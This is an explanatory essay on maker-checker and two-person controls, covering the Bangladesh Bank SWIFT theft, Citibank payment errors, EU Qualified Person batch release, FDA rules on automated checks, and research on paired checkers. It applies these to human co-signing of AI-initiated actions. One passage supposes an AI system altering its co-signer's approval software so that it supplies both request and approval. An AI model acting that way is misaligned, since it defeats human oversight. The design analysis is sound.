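Everyone who handles a bank payment has to work from a screen or a printout, so a maker-checker control is only as reliable as those records. The crews at Minot, by contrast, could have found the warheads by looking through a window.

### From entry to reconciliation

Suppose a central bank owes an engineering firm $2 million and keeps its dollars at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. A clerk, called the maker, enters the amount, the firm's name and account number, and the banks the money should pass through. The software rejects incomplete account numbers and empty fields, but it doesn't check whether the invoice is strange. The clerk might notice, because she usually has the invoice in front of her.

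The payment then waits in a queue until a second user, the checker, opens it. The system does not let the clerk approve her own entry. The checker should catch a mistyped amount, a bill the bank has already paid, or a supplier the clerk has invented, but he can do this only by comparing the entry with the invoice or contract. Some banks make the checker retype the amount without seeing the first entry, so that a slip by either person causes a mismatch. For large sums, many banks add a third person.

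After approval, the bank releases the payment as a message on SWIFT, a network that more than 11,000 financial institutions use to send each other instructions. The New York Fed, which holds the account, moves the money. SWIFT checks the message's format and confirms that it came from the central bank's system. These checks stop a forger working from outside that system, but they can't establish whether anyone at the bank meant to send the message.

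The next step is confirmation. Banks typically keep a printed or electronic copy of each message and a database record, so whoever collects the printouts in the morning should notice a payment that nobody ordered. Finally, someone who neither entered nor approved the payment compares the bank's ledger with the New York Fed's statement. This reconciliation should catch whatever the earlier steps missed, although the money may be gone by then. It also has to cover every message. At Punjab National Bank in India, staff could hide fraudulent SWIFT messages for years because the messages did not feed into the bank's ledger. Compulsory leave can also expose fraud, because a colleague covering for an absent employee may find what that person was hiding.

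### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

On the evening of Thursday 4 February 2016, thieves logged in to the SWIFT system at Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and began ordering transfers out of its account in New York. They asked for about $951 million in 35 payments.

The fullest official account of the break-in is *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), an FBI agent's sworn statement supporting US charges against a North Korean programmer. It alleges that a group working for the North Korean government began more than a year before the theft by emailing bank employees as a supposed job applicant. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the "résumé". The intruders had lasting access to the network by March 2015 and reached the SWIFT system on 29 January 2016. No trial has tested these allegations.

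In Das and Spicer's Reuters report on the theft, a Bangladeshi police investigator said the bank had no firewall and had connected its SWIFT computers with second-hand $10 switches.

The thieves nearly failed because of a clerical mistake. Das and Spicer report that the New York Fed rejected all 35 of the first orders, which lacked the names of the correspondent banks, the next banks in the payment chain. The thieves added the names and resent the orders. Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), filed in a lawsuit over the missing money, instead lists 36 first orders, one of them complete, and says that the thieves corrected and resent only 34 of the other 35. On either count, the New York Fed received 35 usable orders, paid five and stopped 30.

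One of the five sent $20 million to Sri Lanka. The other four sent $81 million to accounts at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in the Philippines. Someone had opened those accounts nine months earlier, with $500 each, in the names of people who did not exist. Most of the money then disappeared into casinos.

### Two accounts and no second person

A government inquiry led by Mohammed Farashuddin, a former governor of the bank, found that the thieves had obtained the user names and passwords of two officials. According to The Daily Star's *The billion-dollar hit job*, which summarises the unpublished report, they used one official's login to generate all 35 messages. The summary does not explain how the messages got past the approval step. The thieves may have used the other login, or the system may have accepted the orders without a separate approval, but in either case no second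 person saw them.

Maker-checker software can only test whether two different accounts took part. This is a reasonable substitute for confirming that two people did, as long as each person keeps control of their own password. At Bangladesh Bank, the two officials entered their passwords on the same system, and an intruder watching that system could collect both in the same way, so requiring a second login added little protection.

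The SWIFT system also required a hardware token, which should have been harder to steal from abroad. Police told reporters that someone had left it plugged into the server, according to Oman Observer's *Bangladesh doubts insiders' role in bank job*. At least half a dozen officials shared responsibility for keeping it safe, and police did not know which of them had left it there.

The resulting messages passed every check SWIFT could make. Shields calls them "real but fraudulent" because they came from the bank's own computers and carried its authentication. Fortune (2016) reported that a New York Fed executive said his staff had "acted properly" in releasing the money, since the hackers had valid credentials.

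Confirmation and reconciliation should still have exposed the theft within hours, but both relied on the system the thieves controlled. Researchers at the security company BAE Systems analysed malware that they linked to the theft and told Reuters that it could delete records of outgoing orders, intercept confirmations, alter the balances on the bank's logs and tamper with the printed copies (Fortune, 2016).

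On Friday morning, a joint director of the bank came to collect the overnight printouts and found none. According to a police report seen by Das and Spicer, he assumed the printer was broken, as it had been before, asked colleagues to fix it and left. Friday and Saturday are the weekend in Bangladesh, and the others went home at about 12:30 p.m. without fixing it. On Saturday the SWIFT software would not start. Staff printed the messages that afternoon, about 40 hours after the thieves had logged in.

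An attentive checker who saw the true orders would very probably have stopped them. In the previous eight months the bank had sent the New York Fed 285 payment instructions, fewer than two per working day, and none of them had paid an individual. Here were 35 in one evening, mostly to individuals. The failure therefore tells us little about how well human checkers judge payments, because the thieves had made sure that the checkers had nothing to judge. (Signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit did look at a transfer before approving it in 2025, but the display was false.)

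Insurance Journal (2016) reported that Farashuddin had found some officials negligent. His committee also had "serious suspicion about collusion of at least two officials", but no conclusive evidence. If that suspicion is right, even separate and well-protected logins might not have helped.

A co-signing system for AI-initiated actions could have the same weakness even if no thief is involved. If an AI system can change the software its co-signer uses to read and approve requests, it could in principle supply both the request and the approval. Giving the co-signer a different user name would not prevent this. The approval would have to depend on something outside the AI system's reach, such as a token that the co-signer takes away after use. The record of what the system did would need the same protection.

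### What stopped most of the money

Other institutions stopped about $870 million of the $951 million. The New York Fed blocked about $850 million, and a Sri Lankan bank returned $20 million.

The New York Fed's success was largely luck, and a person familiar with its handling of the case called it a "total fluke". About ten people in its unit for foreign central banks processed payment requests. Most went through automatically, and when staff looked at one, they mainly checked its format and authentication, and whether it broke US sanctions or money-laundering rules. The unit had no system for spotting unusual payments as they arrived, and usually looked for them the next day. But the RCBC branch was in Jupiter Street, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. Das and Spicer found that this match prompted staff to look more closely.

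Even this filter did not work consistently. Four of the five orders that the New York Fed paid also contained the word "Jupiter". *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016) reports that a source close to Bangladesh Bank told Reuters the New York Fed could not explain why it had paid five orders and stopped 30. The source added that the false names on the four Philippine payments also appeared on some of the stopped orders.

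In Sri Lanka, staff at Pan Asia Banking Corporation noticed that the recipient called itself a "Fundation" and that $20 million was an unusually large transfer. They held the payment for review and then sent the money back.

The thieves had altered Bangladesh Bank's records in Dhaka, but the staff making these checks in New York and Colombo could see the actual orders on their own computers. They could also compare the orders with separate information, such as a sanctions list or the usual size of a transfer. A third approver at Bangladesh Bank would have seen the same altered records and lacked that information.

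Having independent evidence did not prompt anyone to look for fraud. The New York Fed has said that its clients and SWIFT have primary responsibility for preventing unauthorised transfers, while SWIFT denied responsibility for how Bangladesh Bank had set up and run its system. A correctly authenticated order reached New York looking as if someone in Dhaka had approved it, when nobody had. As at Minot, people later in the process could easily assume that someone earlier had done the main check.

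On the first day, the New York Fed sent Dhaka a message querying 12 of the orders because they named individuals and had "varying details". But it sent the query over SWIFT to the system that the thieves had disabled, at nearly 4 a.m. on a Bangladeshi weekend. Two more messages on Friday also failed to get through. When staff in Dhaka discovered the theft on Saturday, they emailed, telephoned and faxed the New York Fed using contact details from its website, but it monitored these only on weekdays. The New York Fed later set up a 24-hour hotline for its roughly 250 account holders. Anyone who queries a suspicious request needs a way to reach the supposed sender without using the system that sent it.

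RCBC had a chance to save most of the rest. Bangladesh Bank's complaint, which gives only one side of the case, describes what happened there on Friday 5 February. By mid-afternoon, about $22.7 million had moved on to another account. At 5:49 p.m. an operations manager at head office reported that large sums had arrived in accounts with no previous activity. Her superiors agreed that this was suspicious, and RCBC froze the accounts at around 7 p.m. Senior sales staff then consulted the manager of the branch that had opened the accounts, who said the customers were wealthy, long-standing clients and their papers were in order. RCBC lifted the freeze at about 7:30 p.m.

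About $58 million was still in the accounts, and it stayed there over a long weekend because Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines. Bangladesh Bank sent stop-payment requests that day, but RCBC had logged off SWIFT and did not read them until Tuesday morning. By 11:37 a.m. the accounts were almost empty.

If the complaint is accurate, the operations manager's check was a good one because she had no part in opening the accounts and judged them from the transactions themselves. Her superiors lost that advantage when they accepted the branch manager's word. An organisation could make the same mistake with an AI system by asking it whether a flagged action was a problem and accepting the answer.

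### Recovery and new controls

The Philippines returned about $15 million in 2016. In November 2026, bdnews24.com reported that $66.4 million was still missing. The Bangladeshi police had just missed the deadline for their investigation report for the hundredth time, and the court gave them until 30 December. A draft charge sheet accuses 64 people, including the bank's governor at the time of the theft, according to sources in the investigation cited by Naya Diganta's *আতিউরসহ অভিযুক্ত ৬৪ জন*.

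Bangladesh Bank sued RCBC in New York, and Prothom Alo's *BB reserve heist* reported that an appeals court ruled in February 2024 that the case could go ahead. Daily Observer's *Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in Philippines* (2025) reported that a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC in September 2025. The order seems to have had little effect so far, since most of the money was still missing more than a year later.

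Before the theft, SWIFT had treated each bank's security as mainly that bank's responsibility. Afterwards it started a Customer Security Programme, and in 2017 it published 16 mandatory and 11 advisory controls. Among other things, users must separate their SWIFT computers from the rest of their network, use more than a password to log in, and divide duties among the people who operate the system. At first, banks only had to declare whether they complied. Since 2021, someone independent of the staff responsible for the controls has had to assess each declaration, and SWIFT can report banks that fall short to their supervisors.

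SWIFT also began offering banks a daily report of the messages they had sent, compiled from its own records and delivered separately from the bank's payment system. This addresses the Bangladesh problem more directly than another approver would, because a thief could delete the bank's copy of an order but not SWIFT's. But the report arrives after the messages have been sent, so it can only help a bank recall the money quickly.

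Five officers in distinct roles now take part in each SWIFT transaction at Bangladesh Bank, according to Bonik Barta's *Bangladesh Bank moves to tighten SWIFT security with AML tools*. That should make staff misconduct harder, and it gives more people a chance to spot an error. But five logins may be little better than two against an intruder who can collect every password typed into one system. Auditors who inspected the bank's SWIFT server in 2025 found that the bank had never reviewed the potential risks to the system.

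The bank has also bought software that screens payments before they leave, but it was not yet in use when Bonik Barta reported in 2026. Such software might not have blocked the 2016 orders, although a government review committee believed it would have. The version Bonik Barta describes compares names, banks and countries with sanctions lists, and the thieves used invented names that no list would contain. It might still have stopped the orders for the same accidental reason as the New York Fed's filter did. A more dependable benefit is that it runs on SWIFT's servers, which an intruder who controls only the bank's servers can't access.

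### Honest errors at Citibank

In 2020, Citibank was handling payments on a large loan to Revlon, a cosmetics company. It meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent them nearly $900 million of its own money. Three people had approved the payment under what the bank called a "six-eye" procedure, and no theft or stolen passwords were involved.

Judge Jesse Furman explained how this happened in his 2021 ruling. In Citibank's loan software, staff had to enter the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it would not leave the bank. Under the bank's manual, this required changing three settings, but the maker, who worked for a contractor in India, changed only one. A colleague there checked the entry, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. Furman found that all three believed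 the one setting was enough.

Adding approvers could not help much while they shared that belief. The second and third approvers looked at the entry and saw exactly what they expected. The software warned that funds would leave the bank, but that was also true of the interest payment they intended to make. A screen showing the total about to go out, next to the $7.8 million due, would have contradicted their belief.

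The maker found the error the next day, during a routine review of completed transactions. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could keep it, partly because they had reasonably believed that a bank like Citibank would not send such a sum by mistake. An appeals court reversed his decision in 2022.

The Financial Times reported a much larger error at Citigroup, the bank's parent, in February 2025. In April 2024, an employee had tried to credit a customer's account with $280 through a rarely used backup screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee should have deleted, and the bank credited the account with $81 trillion. A second employee, whose job was to check the transaction, also missed the error. A third caught it 90 minutes after the credit appeared in the account, and the bank reversed it a few hours later.

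The second employee may have approved the $81 trillion figure without reading it, since it was implausibly large, more than all the companies in the S&P 500 were worth at the time. The third caught the error by noticing a problem with the bank's account balances, a separate record where it was much harder to miss, rather than by checking the request more carefully. Citigroup said its other controls would have kept the money from leaving the bank. The Financial Times also reported that Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before, so errors on that scale regularly got past the first checks.

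## What does a named person's signature add to the release of a medicine?

Drug companies make medicines in batches. In the European Union, a company may not sell a batch until a Qualified Person, an expert whose name goes on the certificate, has certified it. The Qualified Person works mainly from records, as a bank's checker does. Testing the finished medicine can't replace those records. Many tests use up what they test, so the company can test only a sample. If one vial in 1,000 is contaminated, a test of 20 random vials will miss the problem 98 per cent of the time.

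### What the Qualified Person certifies

The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, requires a Qualified Person to sign a statement that every manufacturing stage of a batch complied fully with good manufacturing practice and with the marketing authorisation. The marketing authorisation is the licence that specifies what the medicine contains and how the company makes it. Until the Qualified Person signs, the batch must stay at the factory or travel under quarantine to another approved site, and separate storage or a computer system should keep it out of saleable stock. One person can therefore stop a sale by not signing.

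The certificate covers far more than the Qualified Person who signs it has to check personally. The Commission lists three things that Qualified Persons must ensure themselves: that the company's manufacturing licence permits the certification, that any extra national requirements are met, and that the certification is recorded in a register. They may delegate another 21 points to trained staff or outside companies. Those points include almost everything about the medicine itself, such as the source of the ingredients, the test results and the investigation of anything that went wrong.

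Qualified Persons remain responsible for the delegated points, so when they sign, they are mostly vouching for other people's work. The Commission accepts that they must rely on the company's quality system, but expects them to have continuing assurance that this reliance is justified. For example, before certifying a batch, a Qualified Person should know the outcome of any outside audit of a supplier whose work is critical to the medicine.

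Several Qualified Persons may share responsibility for one batch. If one factory fills the vials and another packs them, the first factory's Qualified Person can confirm the filling in writing, and the person who certifies the finished batch can rely on that confirmation. At Minot, a similar chain of checks made it easy for each group to assume that an earlier one had checked. The Commission reduces this danger by requiring a signed agreement on who is responsible for what, including who judges the effect of any departure from the approved process.

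A Qualified Person's expertise matters most when judging those departures. Suppose a mixer ran for ten minutes longer than the marketing authorisation allows. The Qualified Person may still certify the batch if the medicine meets its registered specifications and a risk assessment finds that any effect is negligible. A clerk could see that the mixing time was wrong but could not tell whether it mattered.

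The EU therefore sets qualifications for the role. Candidates need a suitable university education and at least two years of practical experience, though MedX notes that one year can be enough after a five-year degree and six months after a six-year degree. According to PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations*, the national regulator must register or approve each candidate. They also need detailed knowledge of the steps they take responsibility for, so an expert in tablets may not be competent to certify a vaccine.

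### What the signer stands to lose

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the main EU law on medicines for people, requires each member state to make sure that Qualified Persons do their duty, through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. A member state may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as proceedings for a failure of duty begin. Other penalties depend on national law.

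A Qualified Person usually works for the company whose batches they certify, which gives them a reason to approve a doubtful one, though the possibility of suspension discourages this. EU law also requires the company to enable its Qualified Person to do the job, and to tell the regulator immediately if it replaces that person unexpectedly. A manager can still pressure a Qualified Person who rejects a valuable batch, but can't quietly replace them with someone more willing to approve it.

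Most office approvals lack this combination of a licence to lose and an outside authority to answer to. An organisation that wanted it for AI-initiated actions would have to give co-signers some standing independent of their own management. It would also have to give them time and access to evidence. Otherwise, it would only be choosing in advance whom to blame.

The EU has just adopted a directive to replace the one from 2001. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that it enters into force on 23 December 2026 and that most of its provisions will apply from December 2028. The role of Qualified Person will remain. The compromise text published by the Council of the EU (2026) still refers to control reports that the Qualified Person signs, and *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* reports that the conditions for qualifying have moved to an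 annex but are not much easier to meet.

### The contaminated fluid at Devonport

Fear of losing a licence can make people examine the evidence they have more carefully, but medicines can have faults that nobody notices until patients fall ill.

In early March 1972, doctors at Devonport Hospital in Plymouth, England, realised that five patients who had died had all received dextrose solution through a drip. The health secretary, Sir Keith Joseph, told MPs that all the bottles came from one sub-batch made by Evans Medical at Speke, according to Hansard (1972), the official record of Parliament. Within days, government inspectors at the factory reported that a sterilisation fault could have caused the contamination. They added that similar faults might have affected other batches and other solutions, according to Hansard for 9 March.

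In *Intravenous Infusion of Contaminated Dextrose Solution*, Meers, Calder and colleagues described how the factory had failed to sterilise part of a batch properly. They concluded that at least four of the patients had died of acute endotoxic shock, a collapse caused by bacterial toxins in the blood.

In the July debate recorded in Hansard, the MP David Owen said the company had sent out 666 bottles of the sub-batch in May 1971. Investigators had traced only 155, and a third of those were contaminated. If a third of the rest were too, hospitals might have used about 170 more contaminated bottles without anyone noticing. Joseph replied that the missing bottles had probably done no harm.

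With a third of the bottles contaminated, a random sample of ten would have missed the problem less than 2 per cent of the time. But when a fault affects only part of a batch, the sample has to include that part. Ten or even a hundred bottles from the properly sterilised part would all pass, and anyone relying on the result would approve the batch in good faith.

The government's committee of inquiry, led by the barrister Cecil Clothier, blamed human failings at Evans Medical, from "simple carelessness to poor management of men and plant". It also said that too many people thought sterilising fluids was an easy job that unskilled workers could do with little supervision. Joseph admitted that he would have thought so too. The people approving such a product might well have shared that belief, just as Citibank's three approvers shared a mistaken belief about their software.

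Devonport happened three years before the European Community created the Qualified Person system, so it was not a failure of that system. A Qualified Person who knew the process well might have objected to how the company ran the plant, but would probably have signed if the sterilisation records had looked normal. Joseph told MPs that no practicable system of inspection could catch every error, and that the country also had to rely on the care of everyone who made, distributed and used the fluids.

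The hospital staff prevented further deaths. Their evidence came from the patients, so it didn't depend on the factory's tests or paperwork, and the sub-batch number let them connect the cases. The European Commission now lists this kind of tracing as a purpose of batch release. If a batch turns out to be defective, investigators should be able to identify at once which Qualified Persons signed it off and what records they used, which can help them find the rest of the batch.

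### Second signatures in American factories

The United States has no Qualified Person. Its manufacturing rules instead require each drug company to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject every batch and to review the production records for errors. Several specialists can contribute to the decision, and it doesn't have to wait for one person to return from leave. The drawback is that nobody in the unit has to risk a professional licence when approving a batch.

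American rules also pair people during production, when they can still correct a mistake. One worker adds an ingredient and another verifies it, and the batch record must identify the people who carried out and checked each significant step. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 211.103 Calculation of yield* (2013), one person calculates how much of the expected product a stage has yielded, and a second "independently" verifies the figure.

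A factory that starts with 50 kilograms of powder should get 100,000 tablets of 500 milligrams each. If it gets only 90,000, someone has to find out whether 5 kilograms went to waste or the powder weighed less than the record shows. The second person can best catch an arithmetic error by recalculating the yield from the weights. Someone who reads "90 per cent" before checking the calculation may simply agree with it, a problem that also affects nurses who double-check doses.

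A second signature is also easy to fake, because a worker can add it at the end of a shift without having watched anything. Global Key Solutions' *Q&A With the Experts* advises that a verification is legitimate only if the second person can truthfully say that they witnessed the work. But a false signature looks the same as an honest one to the quality unit, or to a Qualified Person checking that the records are complete. An electronic system that records the time of each signature makes backdating harder, but it doesn't show whether the signer was watching.

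### When a machine does the work

By the early 1980s, drug companies were asking the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how to name the "persons" in a batch record when a computer had carried out or checked a step. The FDA accepted in a guide for its staff, *CPG Sec. 425.500 Computerized Drug Processing* (1982), that a computer might give at least as much assurance as a person. The company had to validate the program, or show by tests that it works reliably, and document its built-in checks. It also had to show that the computer examined the same conditions a person would, at least as accurately.

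In 2008 the FDA wrote the principle into its regulations. The eCFR's *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* lets automated equipment perform certain steps that once needed two people, including adding ingredients, calculating yields and cleaning equipment, as long as "one person checks that the equipment properly performed the operation". The company must also routinely inspect or calibrate the equipment, and only authorised staff may change the master records it follows.

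This is a precedent for changing a two-person rule when a machine takes over one person's job. It is like replacing the clerk in a maker-checker system with an AI system and keeping the supervisor. The FDA regarded the change as a clarification of its existing policy and presented no measurements of how often one person checking a machine misses an error compared with two people working together.

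Several companies argued that a validated system with alarms needs no human check at all. In the final rule, published in the Federal Register (2008), the FDA replied that computers can malfunction and that every automated system needs some human oversight. One company suggested that the checker could just confirm that the system had been validated. The FDA rejected this too, because earlier tests don't establish that the equipment worked properly this time.

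The FDA also refused to let a machine replace the human checker when a person does the work. One comment gave the example of a worker who adds an ingredient while a scanner reads the bar codes to confirm that it is the right one. A scanner may well do this better than a tired colleague, and the 1982 guide had referred to steps "performed, supervised or checked" by a computer. The agency answered that the guide had never allowed companies to eliminate human oversight. A company can use the scanner but still needs the second person. This makes the rule simple to enforce, but it requires some labour that may add little.

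The human check can be light. The FDA does not expect anyone to watch every ingredient being added or to repeat every calculation by hand. It originally proposed having a person verify that the operations "are performed accurately", but softened this after companies took it to mean repeating the machine's work. The company decides how often and how closely someone has to check, based on how complex and reliable the system is.

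Companies also pointed out that a person can often check a machine only by reading what the machine reports. On a fully automated production line for liquids, the operator may have no other way to find out how much of each ingredient was added. The FDA insisted that a human check was necessary there, but didn't explain how the operator could make one. It was more helpful about automated cleaning, where it said a company should find out how reliable the machine's reports are and check them periodically. The company could test whether an alarm works, measure how much cleaning fluid the machine used, or analyse the rinse water independently.

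The rinse water example could help people design checks on AI systems. If a system reports that it has deleted only duplicate files, for example, someone could compare the report with a count of the remaining files from a separate backup system.

Some cleaning machines need an operator to choose a programme from a menu. The FDA decided that this choice doesn't count as performing the cleaning, and it allows the operator of automated equipment to be the one who checks it. So the same worker can start the machine and sign for the result. In laboratories, the FDA kept the requirement for two people, because someone typically sets up and oversees each automated test, and a second person then reviews the records.

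If an organisation treated AI systems like cleaning machines, the same employee could tell one to pay a supplier and approve the payment it prepared. This would protect well enough against software mistakes the employee could recognise, but not against a dishonest employee. The laboratory rule is the better model where fraud is a concern, because the person who gave the instruction could not approve the result.

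The precedent is also weaker for AI systems because a co-signer may have no master record to check the proposed action against. A cleaning machine runs a fixed cycle, and the master record specifies which ingredients a batch needs, so the checker can compare what happened with what should have happened. An AI system that proposes to shut down a server may be responding to a situation nobody has planned for. The quality unit also has to approve the whole batch later, whatever machines did the earlier steps, but a co-signer for an AI-initiated action may be the last person who can stop it.

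### Rules for AI in medicine production

European regulators are deciding how far companies may use AI in making medicines. Draft Annex 22 to the EU's manufacturing guide came from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and an international group of inspectorates. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) reports that public consultation ran from July to October 2025 and no final version had appeared by August 2026. IntuitionLabs still described it as a draft in an update on 19 October.

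The draft would keep generative AI and large language models out of critical manufacturing uses, because the same input can produce different outputs. For less critical uses, it would make trained staff responsible for deciding whether the output is suitable. Under the draft, a company that tests a model less thoroughly because a person will make the final decision should keep records of that person's review, and may need someone to check every output.

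That condition is sensible, because companies could otherwise use the promise of human review to excuse weak testing. But it assumes that reviewers will not become less careful as they get used to the task.

The draft contains its own four-eyes rule. Staff who have seen a model's test data should not help train the model, since they could tune it to pass. Where a company can't keep the two jobs separate, someone who has seen the test data should work on the training only alongside a colleague who has not.

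The ban on language models may not last. Many respondents to the consultation opposed banning particular technologies and preferred rules based on how much harm a use could do, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the EMA is reassessing the ban and arranged a two-day workshop for June and July 2026 to gather expert advice.

In the meantime, companies have to follow the existing rules on computer systems. The FDA has also begun to act under its general manufacturing rules. In April 2026 it sent a manufacturer a warning letter with a separate heading for "Inappropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing", according to Scilife, a software vendor.

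The EU's new medicines law provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new technology under close supervision. *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* suggests that these might include AI-driven quality-control release. Software might then assess the test results that a batch's release depends on. The Qualified Person would still have to sign, but would need a way to tell when the software was wrong.

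## Do two checkers catch more errors than one?

People usually justify a second checker by multiplying the miss rates. If one person misses one error in five, two people should both miss only one in 25. This assumes that each checker looks as carefully as they would alone and that the two tend to miss different errors. Experiments with pairs of checkers give reasons to doubt both assumptions.

### The arithmetic

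Suppose that each checker misses a share m of the errors, and that a pair catches an error whenever either of them notices it. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a share m². In practice their misses usually go together to some extent, because some errors are hard for anyone to see. The correlation r measures this. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both people always miss the same errors. The share that both miss is then

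m² + r·m(1 − m)

The second term is the covariance between the two checkers' scores, where a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0. Each score has a variance of m(1 − m). Multiplying this variance by the correlation r gives the covariance, which is the amount by which the probability that both miss an error exceeds m².

Suppose a person working alone misses 20 per cent of errors. In a pair, each person makes less effort and finds 25 per cent fewer errors, or 60 in every 100 instead of 80, so each misses 40 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, the pair misses 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, which is slightly better than one person alone. If the correlation between their misses, r, is 0.25, the pair misses 0.16 + 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 22 per cent, which is worse. The pair does worse than one person once r passes about 0.17.

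Two people's misses can have a correlation of 0.25 even if they never talk to each other. Suppose that half the errors are easy and each person misses 15 per cent of those, while the other half are hard and each misses 65 per cent. Each person misses 40 per cent overall, and both will miss about 22 per cent of the errors, nearly all of them hard ones.

If each person had still missed only 20 per cent of errors, the pair would have caught at least as many as one person alone, even with a correlation of 1 between their misses. Correlated misses make a second checker less useful, but adding one reduces the number of errors caught only if someone checks less carefully as a result.

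### Less effort in pairs

Social loafing is the tendency to make less effort when other people share responsibility for a task. Cymek measured it in two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Participants did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's result to count made fewer cross-checks than people working alone, and found 25 per cent fewer of the system's failures. Even with both partners' findings combined, the pairs did no better than one person.

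Other participants with partners expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. Each monitored about as well as someone working alone, and as pairs they did better than one person. The participants who checked less did so because they thought nobody would know who had done the checking, and evidently not because having a partner was distracting in itself.

An earlier experiment followed this loss of effort over time. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, gave 36 people, nearly all students, a 48-minute simulation of work in a chemical plant's control room. An automated system reported on the plant's reaction chambers 144 times, and participants could click to see the raw data behind each report. People working alone fully checked 112 reports on average, while people with a partner checked 85 each and covered 125 between them. The pairs did better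 than lone workers for the first eight minutes or so, but most of their lead disappeared as the lone workers improved and the people in pairs slackened slightly.

The remaining difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, though with so few participants the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit. It does suggest where most of the benefit went. If partners had skipped reports independently of each other, they would have covered about 120 between them, slightly fewer than they did. They were not all skipping the same reports. Each was simply skipping too many. (The system made no mistakes during the session, so the experiment measured checking and not the number of errors caught.)

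These partners worked at the same time, but an office approver usually reviews work a colleague has already finished. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. Second checkers who learned from experience that the first made almost no errors checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

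A second checker may understandably become less careful, because most of their checks find nothing. A very good first checker can therefore make the second less effective.

Research outside hospitals is limited but suggests the same. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, found nine studies, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. Several of the studies probably come from the same few laboratories, so they may be weaker evidence than nine independent studies.

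### Pairs who rely on a machine

Automation bias is the habit of following a machine's output, or lack of output, even when other available evidence contradicts it. The psychologist Linda Skitka studied it for NASA with a simple flight simulation in which participants steered, watched gauges and followed their position on a map. Some participants had a computer aid that announced most of the events that needed a response. In a first experiment, which Skitka reported in *Automation*, people with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, while people without it missed only 0.2 of the same six. The aid still helped overall, since people with it responded correctly to 89% of events, compared with 84% for people without it.

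Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. She had 48 students work alone and 96 work in pairs, and told all of them that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not. The aid gave six wrong directives, for example by indicating that a gauge was in its red zone when it visibly wasn't. On average, participants followed 3.25 of the six.

Working in a pair made no significant difference, and neither the word "Verify" beside every directive nor an instruction to verify each one helped significantly. Only explaining beforehand that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, and what errors result, reduced mistakes. Participants who heard this explanation followed 2.59 wrong directives on average, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary instructions. They still followed more than 40 per cent of the wrong directives, and they were no better at noticing events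 that the aid failed to announce.

The participants were students earning course credit, with little at stake. The second member of each pair also had to solve multiplication problems while monitoring, and only the first could press the buttons. A second checker with no other work and the power to block the action might have done better. Skitka mentions a companion study in which professional pilots showed the same bias in two-person crews, but it included no pilots working alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

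In *Lean back or lean in?*, the machine was the first checker. The experiment's 42 participants, again students, searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly already marked the defects. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, and then the robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3.

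Both groups spent the same time searching and uncovered almost all of each picture. Both also said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the result. The most likely explanation is that people working after the robot looked at defects without noticing them. If so, an organisation can't detect this kind of loafing by timing its reviewers or recording whether they opened the documents, and the reviewers may not be aware of it themselves.

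If participants left the robot's correct marks in place, they and the robot together still found about 98 per cent of all the defects, compared with roughly 80 per cent for people alone. That is a good result for a company that wants fewer faulty circuit boards, but it is less reassuring where the few errors a machine makes could be much more serious than the many it avoids.

### Checking medicines twice

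Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. The check is independent if the second nurse works out the answer without knowing the first nurse's result, and primed if she knows it. If a nurse draws up a dose and asks a colleague, "Four millilitres, right?", the colleague already has a number in mind and only has to agree with it. If the colleague reads the chart and calculates the dose herself, a mistake by either nurse will probably produce two different answers. A bank supervisor who approves a clerk's entry is making a primed check, unless the bank has him retype the amount without seeing the clerk's entry.

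Early evidence showed little benefit from double-checking. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single checking. The researchers questioned whether this difference, less than one error per 1,000 medications, mattered clinically.

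A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only 13 studies. Of the three good-quality studies, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking prevented harm to patients, and only three of the 13 explained whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

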